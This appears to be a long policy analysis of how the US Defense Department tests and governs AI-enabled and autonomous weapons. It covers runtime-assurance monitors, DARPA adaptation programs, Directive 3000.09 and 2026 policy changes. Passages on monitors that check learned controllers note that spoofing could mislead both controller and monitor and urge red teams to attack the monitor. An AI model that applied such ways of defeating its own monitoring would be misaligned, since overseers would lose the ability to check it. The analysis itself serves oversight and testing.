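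The Board gave the example of Aegis, a ship's combat system to which engineers had added a second processor. It ran new functions alongside the main system and showed the operator their effect before anyone installed them. The Board thought such a processor could also check commands, rehearse missions and record data for later analysis, like an aircraft's black box.

As the Board described it, the second processor was closer to a test that continued at sea than to a complete runtime assurance system, because it didn't take control when the main one went wrong. Such a test is valuable because it exposes a new function to real radar clutter and aircraft without letting it fire at them. But it can't show what would have happened if the function had been in charge, because the recording contains only the aircraft's reactions to what the crew did. If the new software had turned the ship or challenged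 an aircraft earlier, the aircraft might have reacted differently.

### Assured Autonomy

The Board wrote in 2016 that designers had to both establish trustworthiness at design time and provide ways to deal with "inevitable variations" at run time. Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) quoted this passage when it reported the launch of Assured Autonomy, a DARPA program on the safety of physical machines that learn.

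According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, existing safety standards were mostly for systems with a person in the loop, and existing methods assumed that a system stopped learning once it was in use. The program instead proposed "continual assurance", which would remain provisional. Engineers would prove mathematically what they could before use, and monitors would check the machine's behaviour during use.

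In 2020 DARPA said machine-learning technologies lacked the mathematical framework needed to guarantee correctness. It also called them "inherently unpredictable", which is too strong, because a trained network whose settings no longer change will usually give the same answer to the same input. But nobody can say in advance what answer it will give to every input that testers haven't tried. A monitor that checks the machine's actions can help with this even if nobody understands how the network works.

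The program is good evidence that the limits of testing influenced DARPA's research before it announced CAML and SAIL-ON in 2019. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, published a summary of the work, *Assured Autonomy* (2022). None of this shows that continual assurance worked on a fielded weapon.

### Who tests the monitor?

A critic could reasonably object that adding a monitor leaves the Pentagon with two untested systems instead of one, since the monitor is also software that can fail. According to the department's guidebook, runtime assurance makes a system more complex, uses computing power and needs extra verification of its own. The guidebook also describes defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time as a significant challenge.

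The usual reply is that a simple monitor is much easier to verify than the controller it watches. The border monitor compares one distance with one threshold, whereas a neural network may have millions of adjustable numbers. An engineer can prove that the comparison is right and then concentrate on the sensors and brakes.

Splitting the system can also greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a buyer wants no more than one border crossing in 10,000 flights. Showing this by flying alone would take about 30,000 flights without a crossing. But 300 successful flights would show that the controller heads for the border on no more than about 1% of flights, and 300 staged failures, all caught, would show that the monitor misses no more than about 1% of them. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 10,000 after 600 trials, although the overall confidence could be as low as 90%.

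The multiplication works only if the staged failures resemble the real ones. If testers stage all 300 failures with a healthy GPS signal, but the real failures come from spoofing that misleads both the controller and the monitor, the monitor may miss nearly all the real ones. The failure rate is then close to 1%, a hundred times the buyer's limit. Testers therefore need to attack the monitor directly, which a red team is well suited to do.

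The argument for runtime assurance is convincing for borders, heights, speeds and fuel, where the monitor can be much simpler than the controller. It is weak for recognising objects, because a monitor that detects unfamiliar launchers would probably be another learned system, with the blind spots that Li and colleagues found in common detection methods. The Pentagon's second demand was largely about cases like these, so runtime assurance meets only the easier part of it.

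The critic also worries that a monitor will become an excuse for weak testing. The guidebook gives some grounds for this, since it lists less need for large testing teams and specialised expertise as a possible benefit of runtime assurance. It also describes a better use, in which a reliable fallback lets testers try riskier manoeuvres and stranger conditions without losing the aircraft. The people who run the program decide whether the monitor is used to support more testing or to justify less.

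### What the manuals now require

By the mid-2020s, the Pentagon had written much of the Board's advice into its rules. Its manual on operational testing of AI, which took effect on 9 December 2024, requires testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see, so that nobody can tune the software to pass. The set must include examples unlike the training data, to show how the system performs when conditions change. Testing must continue after the system enters service.

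The manual also requires each program to plan how it will monitor the system in use and identify changes that call for new tests. Test organisations must make it possible to detect "data drift" in good time, meaning that incoming data are moving away from what the model learned from. They must also support monitoring of fielded systems. The Department of Defense's examples are automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version or a "safer" mode if performance becomes a problem. Testers must assess whether users can predict what the machine will do, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. Directive 3000.09 adds further tests for weapons.

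These rules do not require a machine to judge its own limits. A program could apparently comply by having people on the ground watch for drift, even if the machine cannot estimate its chance of success on each task. Testers also have to think of the unfamiliar test examples, so an enemy could still do something the tests did not cover.

The manual contains the department's most detailed rules, but it also leaves out some of the systems that are hardest to test. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The department said it would extend the manual when test procedures for these "advanced types" had matured.

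The Department of Defense issued two guidebooks on developmental testing in 2025. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* appeared in February, and one on autonomous systems, which offers non-binding advice, followed in September. The office behind them accepts the main premise of the argument, writing in the first guidebook that comprehensive testing "has become challenging" for many AI components.

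### Cuts to the test office

DOT&E, the office that issued the 2024 manual, checks that programs follow these rules in operational testing of major weapons. Congress created it in 1983 to be independent of the services that buy the weapons. Its director also decides on exceptions to the manual for programs on the office's oversight list.

In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He said the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. The cuts were supposed to save more than $300 million a year. The order also ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre. CBS News' *Layoffs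 loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported that the institute had to stop all its work for the office.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. By January, the cyber assessment program had 9 of its original 10 positions again, but the land warfare team had only 5 of 19. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing the same audit, gives a higher starting figure, 126, which fits the loss of "nearly 100" reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

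The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in 2024 to 173 in 2025. By GAO's staffing figures, the office went from about three programs per position to nearly six in June 2025, then just under four in January 2026. These averages understate the difficulty, because GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. For about two months, they also had no access to the institute's central collection of test data.

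Many newer programs were never on the list. In February 2026, it included only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track route for buying weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some of the office's staff feared that the services would use such routes to avoid operational testing.

The Board's work gives some support to Hegseth's complaint about speed, because in 2016 it too criticised the Pentagon's test process as rigid. But the Board recommended involving testers earlier and keeping them involved for the life of the system, which takes more of their time. In December 2025 GAO was still asking the Pentagon to involve testers early and test repeatedly. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according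 to the Office of Senator Warren.

Congress pushed back in the defense act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and explain why the office's annual reports had disappeared from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, described the removal as covering all the office's public reports.

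GAO's figures don't separate AI from other weapons, so they can't show how many learning systems have had less testing because the testing office is smaller. Testing would have limits even with a full staff, but a smaller office makes them matter more. A weakness that testers could have found may now first appear in use, and the missing reports make it harder for outsiders to learn which weaknesses the testers did find.

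## Predictable failure as policy: Directive 3000.09 and the governable principle

Testers can measure how a weapon performs, but policymakers have to decide how well it must perform and what it should do when it falls short. The Pentagon set its rules for weapons with autonomous functions in Directive 3000.09. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version on 21 November 2012, four months after the Defense Science Board's first study, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a new version on 25 January 2023.

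Both versions of the directive exclude cyberspace systems and unarmed drones. They therefore don't cover a reconnaissance drone that mislabels a missile launcher as a truck, unless the drone itself carries a missile.

### Probability and consequences

The purpose of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that nobody meant to target, and the term includes unacceptable collateral damage. The directive's list of possible causes of failure includes coding errors, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It therefore covered novelty, though under another name, six years before DARPA announced SAIL-ON.

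If a weapon fails on a share *p* of its missions and a failure does harm *c* on average, the expected harm per mission is *pc*. Coping with surprise lowers *p*, and recognising trouble and stopping lowers *c*. Halving either one halves the expected harm, so the goal of reducing that harm doesn't by itself favour either of the Pentagon's two demands.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines "minimizing" unintended engagements as reducing them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A weapon that avoided unintended engagements by never firing would not meet this definition. The directive doesn't give a number for "acceptable", but it makes the department's research chief responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

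### What each clause asks of the machine

| Clause | 2012 version | 2023 version | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive adversaries | The weapon functions "as anticipated" against them | The same, when they take "realistic and practicable countermeasures" | Some tolerance of novelty |
| Unfinished engagements | If it can't finish in the intended time, it stops or seeks an operator's input | If it can't finish within the intended time, area and other limits, it stops or obtains an operator's input | Self-assessment, mostly of simple quantities |
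| Lost communications | An unmanned vehicle's semi-autonomous weapon must not choose new targets | No such clause | Neither |

"As anticipated" is hard to reconcile with "adaptive adversaries", since an adaptive adversary tries to do what nobody anticipated. The clause makes more sense if "as anticipated" refers to results. A commander can anticipate that a drone will reach a bridge without knowing which route it will take around a new radar. On this reading, the weapon has to handle some novelty.

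The words added in 2023 limit the requirement to practicable countermeasures. A coat of paint or a cardboard box is practicable, but the football-field-sized patches that RAND's researchers thought an enemy might need against aircraft hardly are. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, pointed out another change in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The 2012 measures had to "ensure" that weapons met these standards, but the 2023 measures have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do, which Scharre called a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because even 3,000 flawless trials can't ensure that a weapon will work.

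The clause on unfinished engagements comes closest to the demand for self-assessment. Suppose a commander gives an armed drone half an hour to strike a launcher. With four minutes left, the drone is 12 km away and flies at 40 metres per second, so it needs five minutes. It must stop or ask an operator whether to continue. The drone can work out that it will be late with simple arithmetic from its distance, its speed and the time left, provided that nobody has spoofed its position.

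The 2012 clause limited only time. The 2023 version adds geography and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", and Scharre concluded that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and space. Environmental limits can be much harder for the machine to check than time or location. It needs a sensor to check for a minimum visibility of 3 km, and to follow a rule such as "attack only where the recognition software works reliably", it would have to fully assess its own abilities. But commanders don't have to set such a limit. If a drone mistakes a bus for a launcher and can reach it within the permitted time and area, this clause won't stop the attack.

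The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required a weapon to "seek" an operator's input before continuing. A designer could have argued that a drone complied if it requested input during a radio blackout, got no reply and carried on. The 2023 version changed "seek" to "obtain", so a drone that can't reach an operator has to stop.

The lost-communications clause concerned semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned vehicle and its link failed or degraded, it was not allowed to start selecting targets itself. A timer and a fixed rule are enough to meet this requirement, so the machine needn't recognise anything new or estimate its own competence. The software that guides Ukrainian drones over the last kilometre would have met it, because it usually follows a target that a pilot has picked.

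The 2023 text omits the clause, but this probably changed less than it seems. The clause was one of the conditions for avoiding a review by senior officials. In 2023 the department restricted the same exemption to weapons with no mode meant for autonomous operation. A drone that begins choosing targets when it loses contact has such a mode, so it needs the review under either version. The department did, however, drop an explicit design rule that losing a link must not expand a weapon's authority.

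### People do the adapting

Most of what the department added on novelty in 2023 concerns people and organisations, and doesn't require the weapon itself to notice a change or correct for it. Before a weapon enters service, reviewers must confirm that "a monitoring regime is in place" to detect changes in its environment, its data and its use. Testers must check that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data, and reviewers must see evidence that engineers can do so quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

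This choice makes sense when the machines return between missions and engineers can fix them quickly. It helps less during a single long mission, or against a trick the enemy has saved for the first day of a war.

The directive may also discourage machines that adapt by themselves. Since 2023, a modified version of an approved weapon has needed a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. Scharre called this addition particularly consequential. The rule is easy to apply when a contractor delivers new software. But a weapon that learns in the field changes its algorithm a little on every mission, and these changes might add up to a substantial one even if each is minor. The directive doesn't set a point at which such a weapon needs a new review, so a cautious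 program manager has a reason to buy one that doesn't learn during use.

### Who reviews what

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against equipment such as missiles and aircraft. In 2023 the department extended the exemption to systems that defend uncrewed vehicles.

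The exemption for defensive systems covers the kind of work Patriot was doing in 2003, when it shot down two friendly aircraft. Exempt systems may target only "materiel," meaning equipment rather than people, but a fighter jet counts as equipment even with a crew inside. The exemption is reasonable because incoming missiles leave very little time for human decisions, and exempt systems must still meet the directive's standards for testing and operator training. Even so, the best-documented unintended engagements by a highly automated American weapon involved a type of system that the senior officials don't have to review.

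The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent need. Under the 2012 directive, the three officials had to request the waiver together. Scharre noticed that the 2023 text replaced "and" with "or", so in theory any one of them can now ask alone. The 2012 waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews.

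### The governable principle

On 21 February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to all of the department's AI, in weapons and elsewhere, and the 2023 directive repeats them in full. Under the governable principle, the department will build AI that fulfils its intended functions and can "detect and avoid unintended consequences". The design must also include a way to disengage a fielded system, or switch it off, if it starts doing things nobody intended.

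Taken literally, the first half of the governable principle requires more self-assessment than anything else in the directive. A machine needs some representation of the intended consequences to detect an unintended one, and it has to do so early enough to avoid it. A drone that has mistaken a new launcher for a truck may get no early sign that anything is wrong.

The second half requires much less. An off switch is enough if an operator can see the unintended behaviour and reach the machine, which needn't detect the problem itself. Neither half requires the machine to finish its task when conditions change unexpectedly, so one that shuts down safely every time could be fully governable but nearly useless.

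The principles began as a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technology experts that advised the Secretary. Its October 2019 version referred to unintended "harm or disruption" and provided for "human or automated" disengagement of systems that showed escalatory or other unintended behaviour. The adopted version refers more broadly to unintended consequences, which needn't be harmful, and no longer specifies who or what disengages the system. That omission matters because an off switch that only a remote operator can use stops working when communications fail. The earlier wording explicitly included the option of an automatic one.

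Testing a weapon against either version is hard. The 2023 directive acknowledges this indirectly by assigning two offices to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements".

### Predictable failure and the machine that improvises

A machine fails predictably if the people relying on it know beforehand what it will do when it can't do its task, even if they don't know when or why that will happen. The rule "Stop, or get an operator's input" makes failure predictable in this way, and so does the ability to disengage. Most of these clauses have predictable failure in common, though neither the directive nor the principles use that phrase.

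The hard case is a machine that handles surprises well by improvising. Its handlers may be less able to predict what it will do than they are with a machine that simply gives up. Imagine two armed drones in unfamiliar conditions:

| | Succeeds | Stops safely | Attacks the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone that stops | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| The drone that improvises | 85% | 12% | 3% |

If a success scores 1, a safe stop 0 and an attack on the wrong thing −*l*, the first drone averages 0.40 − 0.01*l* and the second, the improviser, averages 0.85 − 0.03*l*. The improviser is better as long as *l* is below 22.5. If a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a success is good, the improviser averages 0.55 and the first drone 0.30. If it is thirty times as bad, the improviser averages −0.05 and shouldn't fly, while the first drone still averages 0.10.

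This comparison treats the 3% as known. But testers would have measured it on surprises they had thought of, and an improvising machine may respond quite differently to others. If the true figure in war is 10% and the success rate is unchanged, the improviser is better only when *l* is below 5. At *l* = 10 it averages −0.15. The case for predictable failure therefore depends more on how far the improviser's average record can be trusted than on the average itself.

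The drone that stops also has a weakness, because it stops only when it recognises that something is wrong. If its detector were as unreliable as the common ones that Li and colleagues tested, it would stop for the surprises it noticed and carry on through the rest, so its 1% is also uncertain. A system needs good self-assessment to fail predictably, unless a clock or a map is enough to trigger the stop.

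Stopping isn't always safe, either. When a ballistic missile is heading for a crowded base, more people may die if the defence system terminates the engagement than if it acts on a guess. Simple lost-link rules have a weakness too, because an enemy can learn a predictable response as easily as a friend can.

Designers can resolve much of the conflict by fixing a system's limits and leaving its actions free within them. A drone can take a route that nobody foresaw and still be certain to stay inside a valley, finish within the hour and hold its fire until someone approves. Its operators can then predict the worst outcome without knowing the path. Runtime assurance works this way, and it fits the clause on unfinished engagements well. It doesn't help when the drone improvises in choosing targets. A drone that classifies an unfamiliar vehicle as probably a new kind of launcher, and selects it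 for attack, is adapting as the Pentagon hoped. If the classification is wrong, the attack is an unintended engagement even though the drone stayed within every limit.

### Sound, vague or slow?

Defenders of the directive consider it a workable set of checks. Experts told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the revision had turned a vague review into a clear procedure without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons. Scharre, who had worked on the earlier version, welcomed many of the same changes, including a flowchart and a working group that advises whether a weapon needs review. He also listed the places where the new text is weaker.

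Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. It cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review since 2012. Human Rights Watch also reported that a Pentagon official, when asked in January 2023 whether any had, declined to comment on individual weapons.

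There may be no known reviews because nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, because every candidate qualified for an exemption, or because the reviews were secret. The directive may also have worked by deterring program managers from proposing such weapons. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and that is a fair complaint.

The complaint about vagueness is strongest for the central requirement, that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. "Acceptable levels" of failure has the same problem. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a missile interceptor and an armed drone over a town need different amounts of supervision, but without a defined threshold, no one can show that a program falls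 short.

The definitions underneath these requirements are also in dispute, including the meaning of "autonomous weapons". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update instead. One source of confusion is the change in how the directive defines "target selection". The 2012 version defined it as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", and the 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. Suppose an AI system studies drone video and proposes 50 targets, and an officer approves all 50 in ten minutes. The officer selected them under the old definition, but the software arguably did under the new one. Yet the 2023 text also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify and prioritise potential targets as long as the operator keeps control of the decision, and it is unclear whether approving a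 target every 12 seconds counts as control.

Others think the rules are too slow for war. The directive requires a new review when expected countermeasures change, so if a review took, say, 90 days and the enemy changed tactics every 60, a weapon that needed a new review for each fix would always be out of date. The problem is less serious than it sounds, because most of the weapons the services use today are exempt, small fixes don't need a new review, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the process. There is little public evidence that the directive has delayed any particular weapon. The lack of a clear standard seems to be the larger fault, and it also slows honest program managers, who have to guess what reviewers will accept.

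### New orders in 2026

Impatience with such rules shaped policy in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first and described moving too slowly as more dangerous than imperfectly aligned AI. It also called for AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which soon led to a dispute with Anthropic.

On 5 June President Trump signed NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The memorandum gave the department until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. No updated version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. That text includes the five AI principles, so they probably still apply to weapons. Their future is less secure, because the memorandum doesn't mention them and orders agencies to bring all their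 relevant policies into line with its own.

NSPM-11 requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines "robustness" as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is almost the same as the Pentagon's first demand, that AI handle surprise. "Controllability" is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Any monitor, human or machine, can do that, so the definition doesn't require the system to recognise its own limits. If the new directive follows this wording, policy will put more emphasis on handling surprise and less on self-assessment.

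Observers disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption, whereas Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the administration becoming more careful than it was in 2025. The text supports both readings, since it orders faster adoption as well as testing, accountability and research on reliability. The updated directive will be better evidence of whether speed or caution matters more.

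Congress may settle some of this by law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would make the directive's review process statutory, so that a later Secretary could not simply rewrite it. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft requires that people be able to supervise weapons, intervene and take manual control, and it would set up a central record of failures and near misses. The department could use that record to learn how often its weapons fail unpredictably, which it has had no way to do since 2012. The draft also requires the operational test office to confirm that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, in the same year that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. And it urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so its sponsors evidently don't expect the safeguards to hold back their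 use.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already supplying its Claude AI models to the department when the "any lawful use" policy appeared. It was willing to support most military work but wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement in February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might prove important for national defence. But he objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them and would put troops and civilians at risk. He offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable.

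Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement. They objected to a supplier writing its own limits into the contract, arguing that the law and the department's policies already set limits and that a private company should not decide how the military operates. When Anthropic kept its exclusions, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

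The two sides disagreed less about reliability than their quarrel suggests. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, but it requires evidence that they work as anticipated against an adaptive adversary. If Amodei was right about the reliability of early 2026 models, a weapon built on one should have failed that review, so the exclusion would have mattered only if the review was weak or waived. How much a supplier's restriction adds therefore depends on how far one trusts the government's checks, which rely on a test office that had lost many of its staff.

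The Pentagon's worry also has some force, and it too concerns predictable failure. If a company can switch off a model or change it remotely, a commander's system may stop for reasons no test would reveal. NSPM-11 addresses this by requiring that contracts or other means ensure no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) described this provision as a ban on vendors "pulling the plug". Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

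That removes one cause of sudden failure but doesn't make the models more reliable. It may also remove a safeguard, since the supplier is sometimes the first to learn of a dangerous fault. Under the memorandum, the supplier could still report the fault, but the government would decide whether to keep using the model.

### A command built to adapt

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star officer. He said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service is also to create its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

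The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set a target of 7 January for sending the president a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. Such a command needs legislation, though according to the memo, the Secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act.

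Hegseth was talking about people adapting. His plan is to link troops with engineers and entrepreneurs, and to move money and decisions closer to front-line units so that they can change their drones quickly. This applies the directive's method of rapid reprogramming on a much larger scale, and it avoids the problem of a weapon rewriting itself between reviews. It could also produce far more modified weapons than three senior officials can examine, especially if each unit alters its own. Somebody would then have to decide which changes are "substantial", a term the directive doesn't define.

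## How these needs became DARPA program goals

Under Directive 3000.09 and Hegseth's plan for a new command, people do most of the adapting to surprise. DARPA had been funding research on whether machines could do more of it. To turn a military need into a research program, the agency had to choose a goal that scientists could pursue and a way to measure their progress. Some needs changed considerably in the process, and others were left out.

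### The third wave

In September 2018 DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion in new and existing programs. DARPA (2018) described a first wave of AI, from the 1960s, in which engineers wrote rules by hand, and a second, from the 1990s, in which programs learned statistical patterns from large amounts of data. DARPA wanted a third wave of "contextual adaptation", in which machines would recognise new situations and adjust to them.

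Walker argued that a machine's training had to cover every eventuality, which was costly and "ultimately impossible". There are too many possible situations to train on them all, just as there are too many to test, so he was right that machines will meet cases they haven't trained on. But they won't necessarily fail in those cases. A machine that generalises well doesn't need an example of everything, just as someone who has learned to drive on 50 roads can usually manage the 51st.

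DARPA also expected progress to come from "pushing beyond second-wave machine learning techniques". But general-purpose language models, which can now pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions, came largely from applying second-wave methods to far more data. DARPA identified a real gap in 2018 but seems to have underrated this way of narrowing it.

CAML and SAIL-ON followed within six months. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI to Tell You When It's Dumb* (2019) presented CAML as part of a wider effort to turn AI from a useful tool into a "collaborative partner".

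### Lifelong Learning Machines

DARPA began working on adaptation before AI Next. In March 2017 it announced Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), a four-year program on systems that keep learning during use. The program's manager, Hava Siegelmann, said in DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017) that programmers could not anticipate every surprise. To prepare a system for a new situation, engineers had to take it out of service and retrain it. In 2019, DARPA added that, because of catastrophic forgetting, they had to retrain it on the old and new data together.

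Most of the examples in the public announcement involved driverless cars. DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), part of the agency's budget request to Congress, gave a more military reason. It said that machines engineers had fully configured before deployment had difficulty with "in-the-field mission changes" and unexpected data.

Many of the research ideas came from biology. According to DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018), a team at the University of California, Irvine, planned to study how the brain's hippocampus and cortex store memories. The team hoped to build a system that predicts outcomes by comparing new inputs with old ones. A team at Tufts University was studying how salamanders regenerate, aiming to make robots that can alter their own structure.

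For safety, L2M also required machines to learn only within limits they could not override. It required researchers to develop ways to monitor the machines, restrict how far they adapted, and intervene. This resembles the later policy of setting a weapon's limits and allowing it some freedom within them. But a machine can stay within its limits and still be unable to tell when it is performing badly.

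The 2017 announcement did not address enemies. DARPA dealt with deception in a separate program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which it described in the budget request as expanding on technical challenges that had come up in L2M. Learning and deception are closely related problems, since an enemy can mislead a machine that learns from whatever it encounters.

### SAIL-ON and its division of labour

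When DARPA announced SAIL-ON in February 2019, the first difficulty it listed was reacting to "an adversary's surprise actions", ahead of weather and terrain. The program's manager, Ted Senator, said the military couldn't copy the makers of self-driving cars, whose software had learned about rare events from tens of millions of miles of driving on roads with known rules. Collecting as much data for military vehicles that travel off-road in hostile places would be impractical, he said, let alone for machines in the air or at sea.

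This argument is good when applied to enemies, because an army can't collect data from a war before it happens. It is weaker for terrain and weather, because an army can drive its vehicles through deserts and snow in peacetime, though collecting millions of miles of data would take a long time.

Senator wanted a machine to recognise that the world had changed, work out how, adapt its response and then update its model of the world. These steps did not include telling an operator. DARPA compared the process to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military description of how people make decisions in combat.

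Earlier work had dealt with parts of the problem. DARPA's BRASS program aimed to restructure software automatically when stated assumptions about its computing resources no longer held. SAIL-ON went further by including unstated assumptions. Researchers had also built image classifiers that could detect a new class, such as letters appearing among the digits they had been trained on. DARPA wrote in its call for proposals that such techniques didn't apply when the environment, the task or the goals changed during use.

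The call divided the work among three groups, so that nobody would set their own exam:

- Novelty teams each took one domain that AI could already handle, such as chess, poker or image recognition, and wrote software that altered it. DARPA called this software a novelty generator.
- Agent teams built systems to detect the changes and respond to them. Each system had to work in several domains, which made it harder to succeed with a trick that suited only one.
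- A government team checked the agents' results independently and ran a final test on a military problem.

DARPA preferred generators that produced unpredictable changes over generators that picked from a long prepared list. With a list of 500 changes, an agent's developers could write a response to each, and a high score would mostly reflect that preparation. The call's most important challenge for the novelty teams was to create changes that neither the agents nor their developers could easily predict.

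But other parts of the design made prediction easier. The novelty and agent teams jointly revised the hierarchy of novelty types, and the agent teams gave feedback on the generators. The developers therefore knew what kinds of change to expect, which an enemy wouldn't tell them, though they didn't know which ones would occur.

The program was to last 42 months, from October 2019 to spring 2023. In the first 18 months, the teams would build their basic systems while DARPA chose the military problem. The government team would spend the next 12 months building a novelty generator for that problem and the last 12 improving it and running the test. The teams therefore began developing their agents on games and other civilian tasks before DARPA had chosen the military problem.

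### Two scores and a count of examples

DARPA planned to plot two scores against the number of novel examples an agent had met. In poker, an example might be one hand played after sevens suddenly became wild. One score would measure whether the agent correctly identified that something had changed, and the other how effective its actions were afterwards. Separate scores make sense because an agent can notice a change without responding well to it, and vice versa.

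Suppose two poker programs both perform at a level of 100 until the rule changes. Program A falls to 40 for 20 hands, then works out the new rule and recovers to 90. Program B plays a style that depends less on the exact rules, so it falls only to 70, but it never improves. For any number of hands *n* of at least 20, A's average after the change is

(20 × 40 + (*n* − 20) × 90) / *n* = 90 − 1,000/*n*.

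Agent A overtakes agent B after 50 hands of poker and averages 85 to B's 70 over 200 hands, but it averages only 40 over the first 20. An agent that learns can therefore do very well in a long tournament and still be the wrong choice for a war. A poker program loses chips with each example it learns from, but an air force that meets a longer-range missile may lose a jet each time. Plotting performance against the number of examples shows those early losses, which a single average over the whole tournament would hide.

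DARPA made some allowances for the difficulty of the task. Agent teams could state what information their systems would need from the generator, such as being told that a change had occurred, although DARPA wanted the systems to need as little as possible. DARPA could also use the mid-term evaluations to adjust targets that had proved too ambitious. That is reasonable in exploratory research, but an agent that met the final targets would not necessarily have met the original ones.

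### A generator in place of an enemy

DARPA treated SAIL-ON as basic research, which the Pentagon defines as study without specific applications or products in mind. DARPA encouraged the teams to make their software open source and didn't expect to restrict publication. Outsiders could therefore examine much of the work, but this openness probably also meant the main experiments didn't use secret information about real enemy weapons.

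The program goals also left out the enemy, which was a larger loss. A novelty generator doesn't target an agent's weak spots as an enemy would, so an agent's average score could be much better than its results in war. DARPA planned to use a generator even for the final military test.

This choice was scientifically reasonable, because an opponent who adapted to each agent would give each one a different test, making the scores hard to compare. GARD did include simulated attacks, but its stated purpose was to protect machine-learning systems against deceptive data. Neither program, as DARPA described it, included an enemy who fields a new weapon, watches how the machine adjusts and then changes tactics again.

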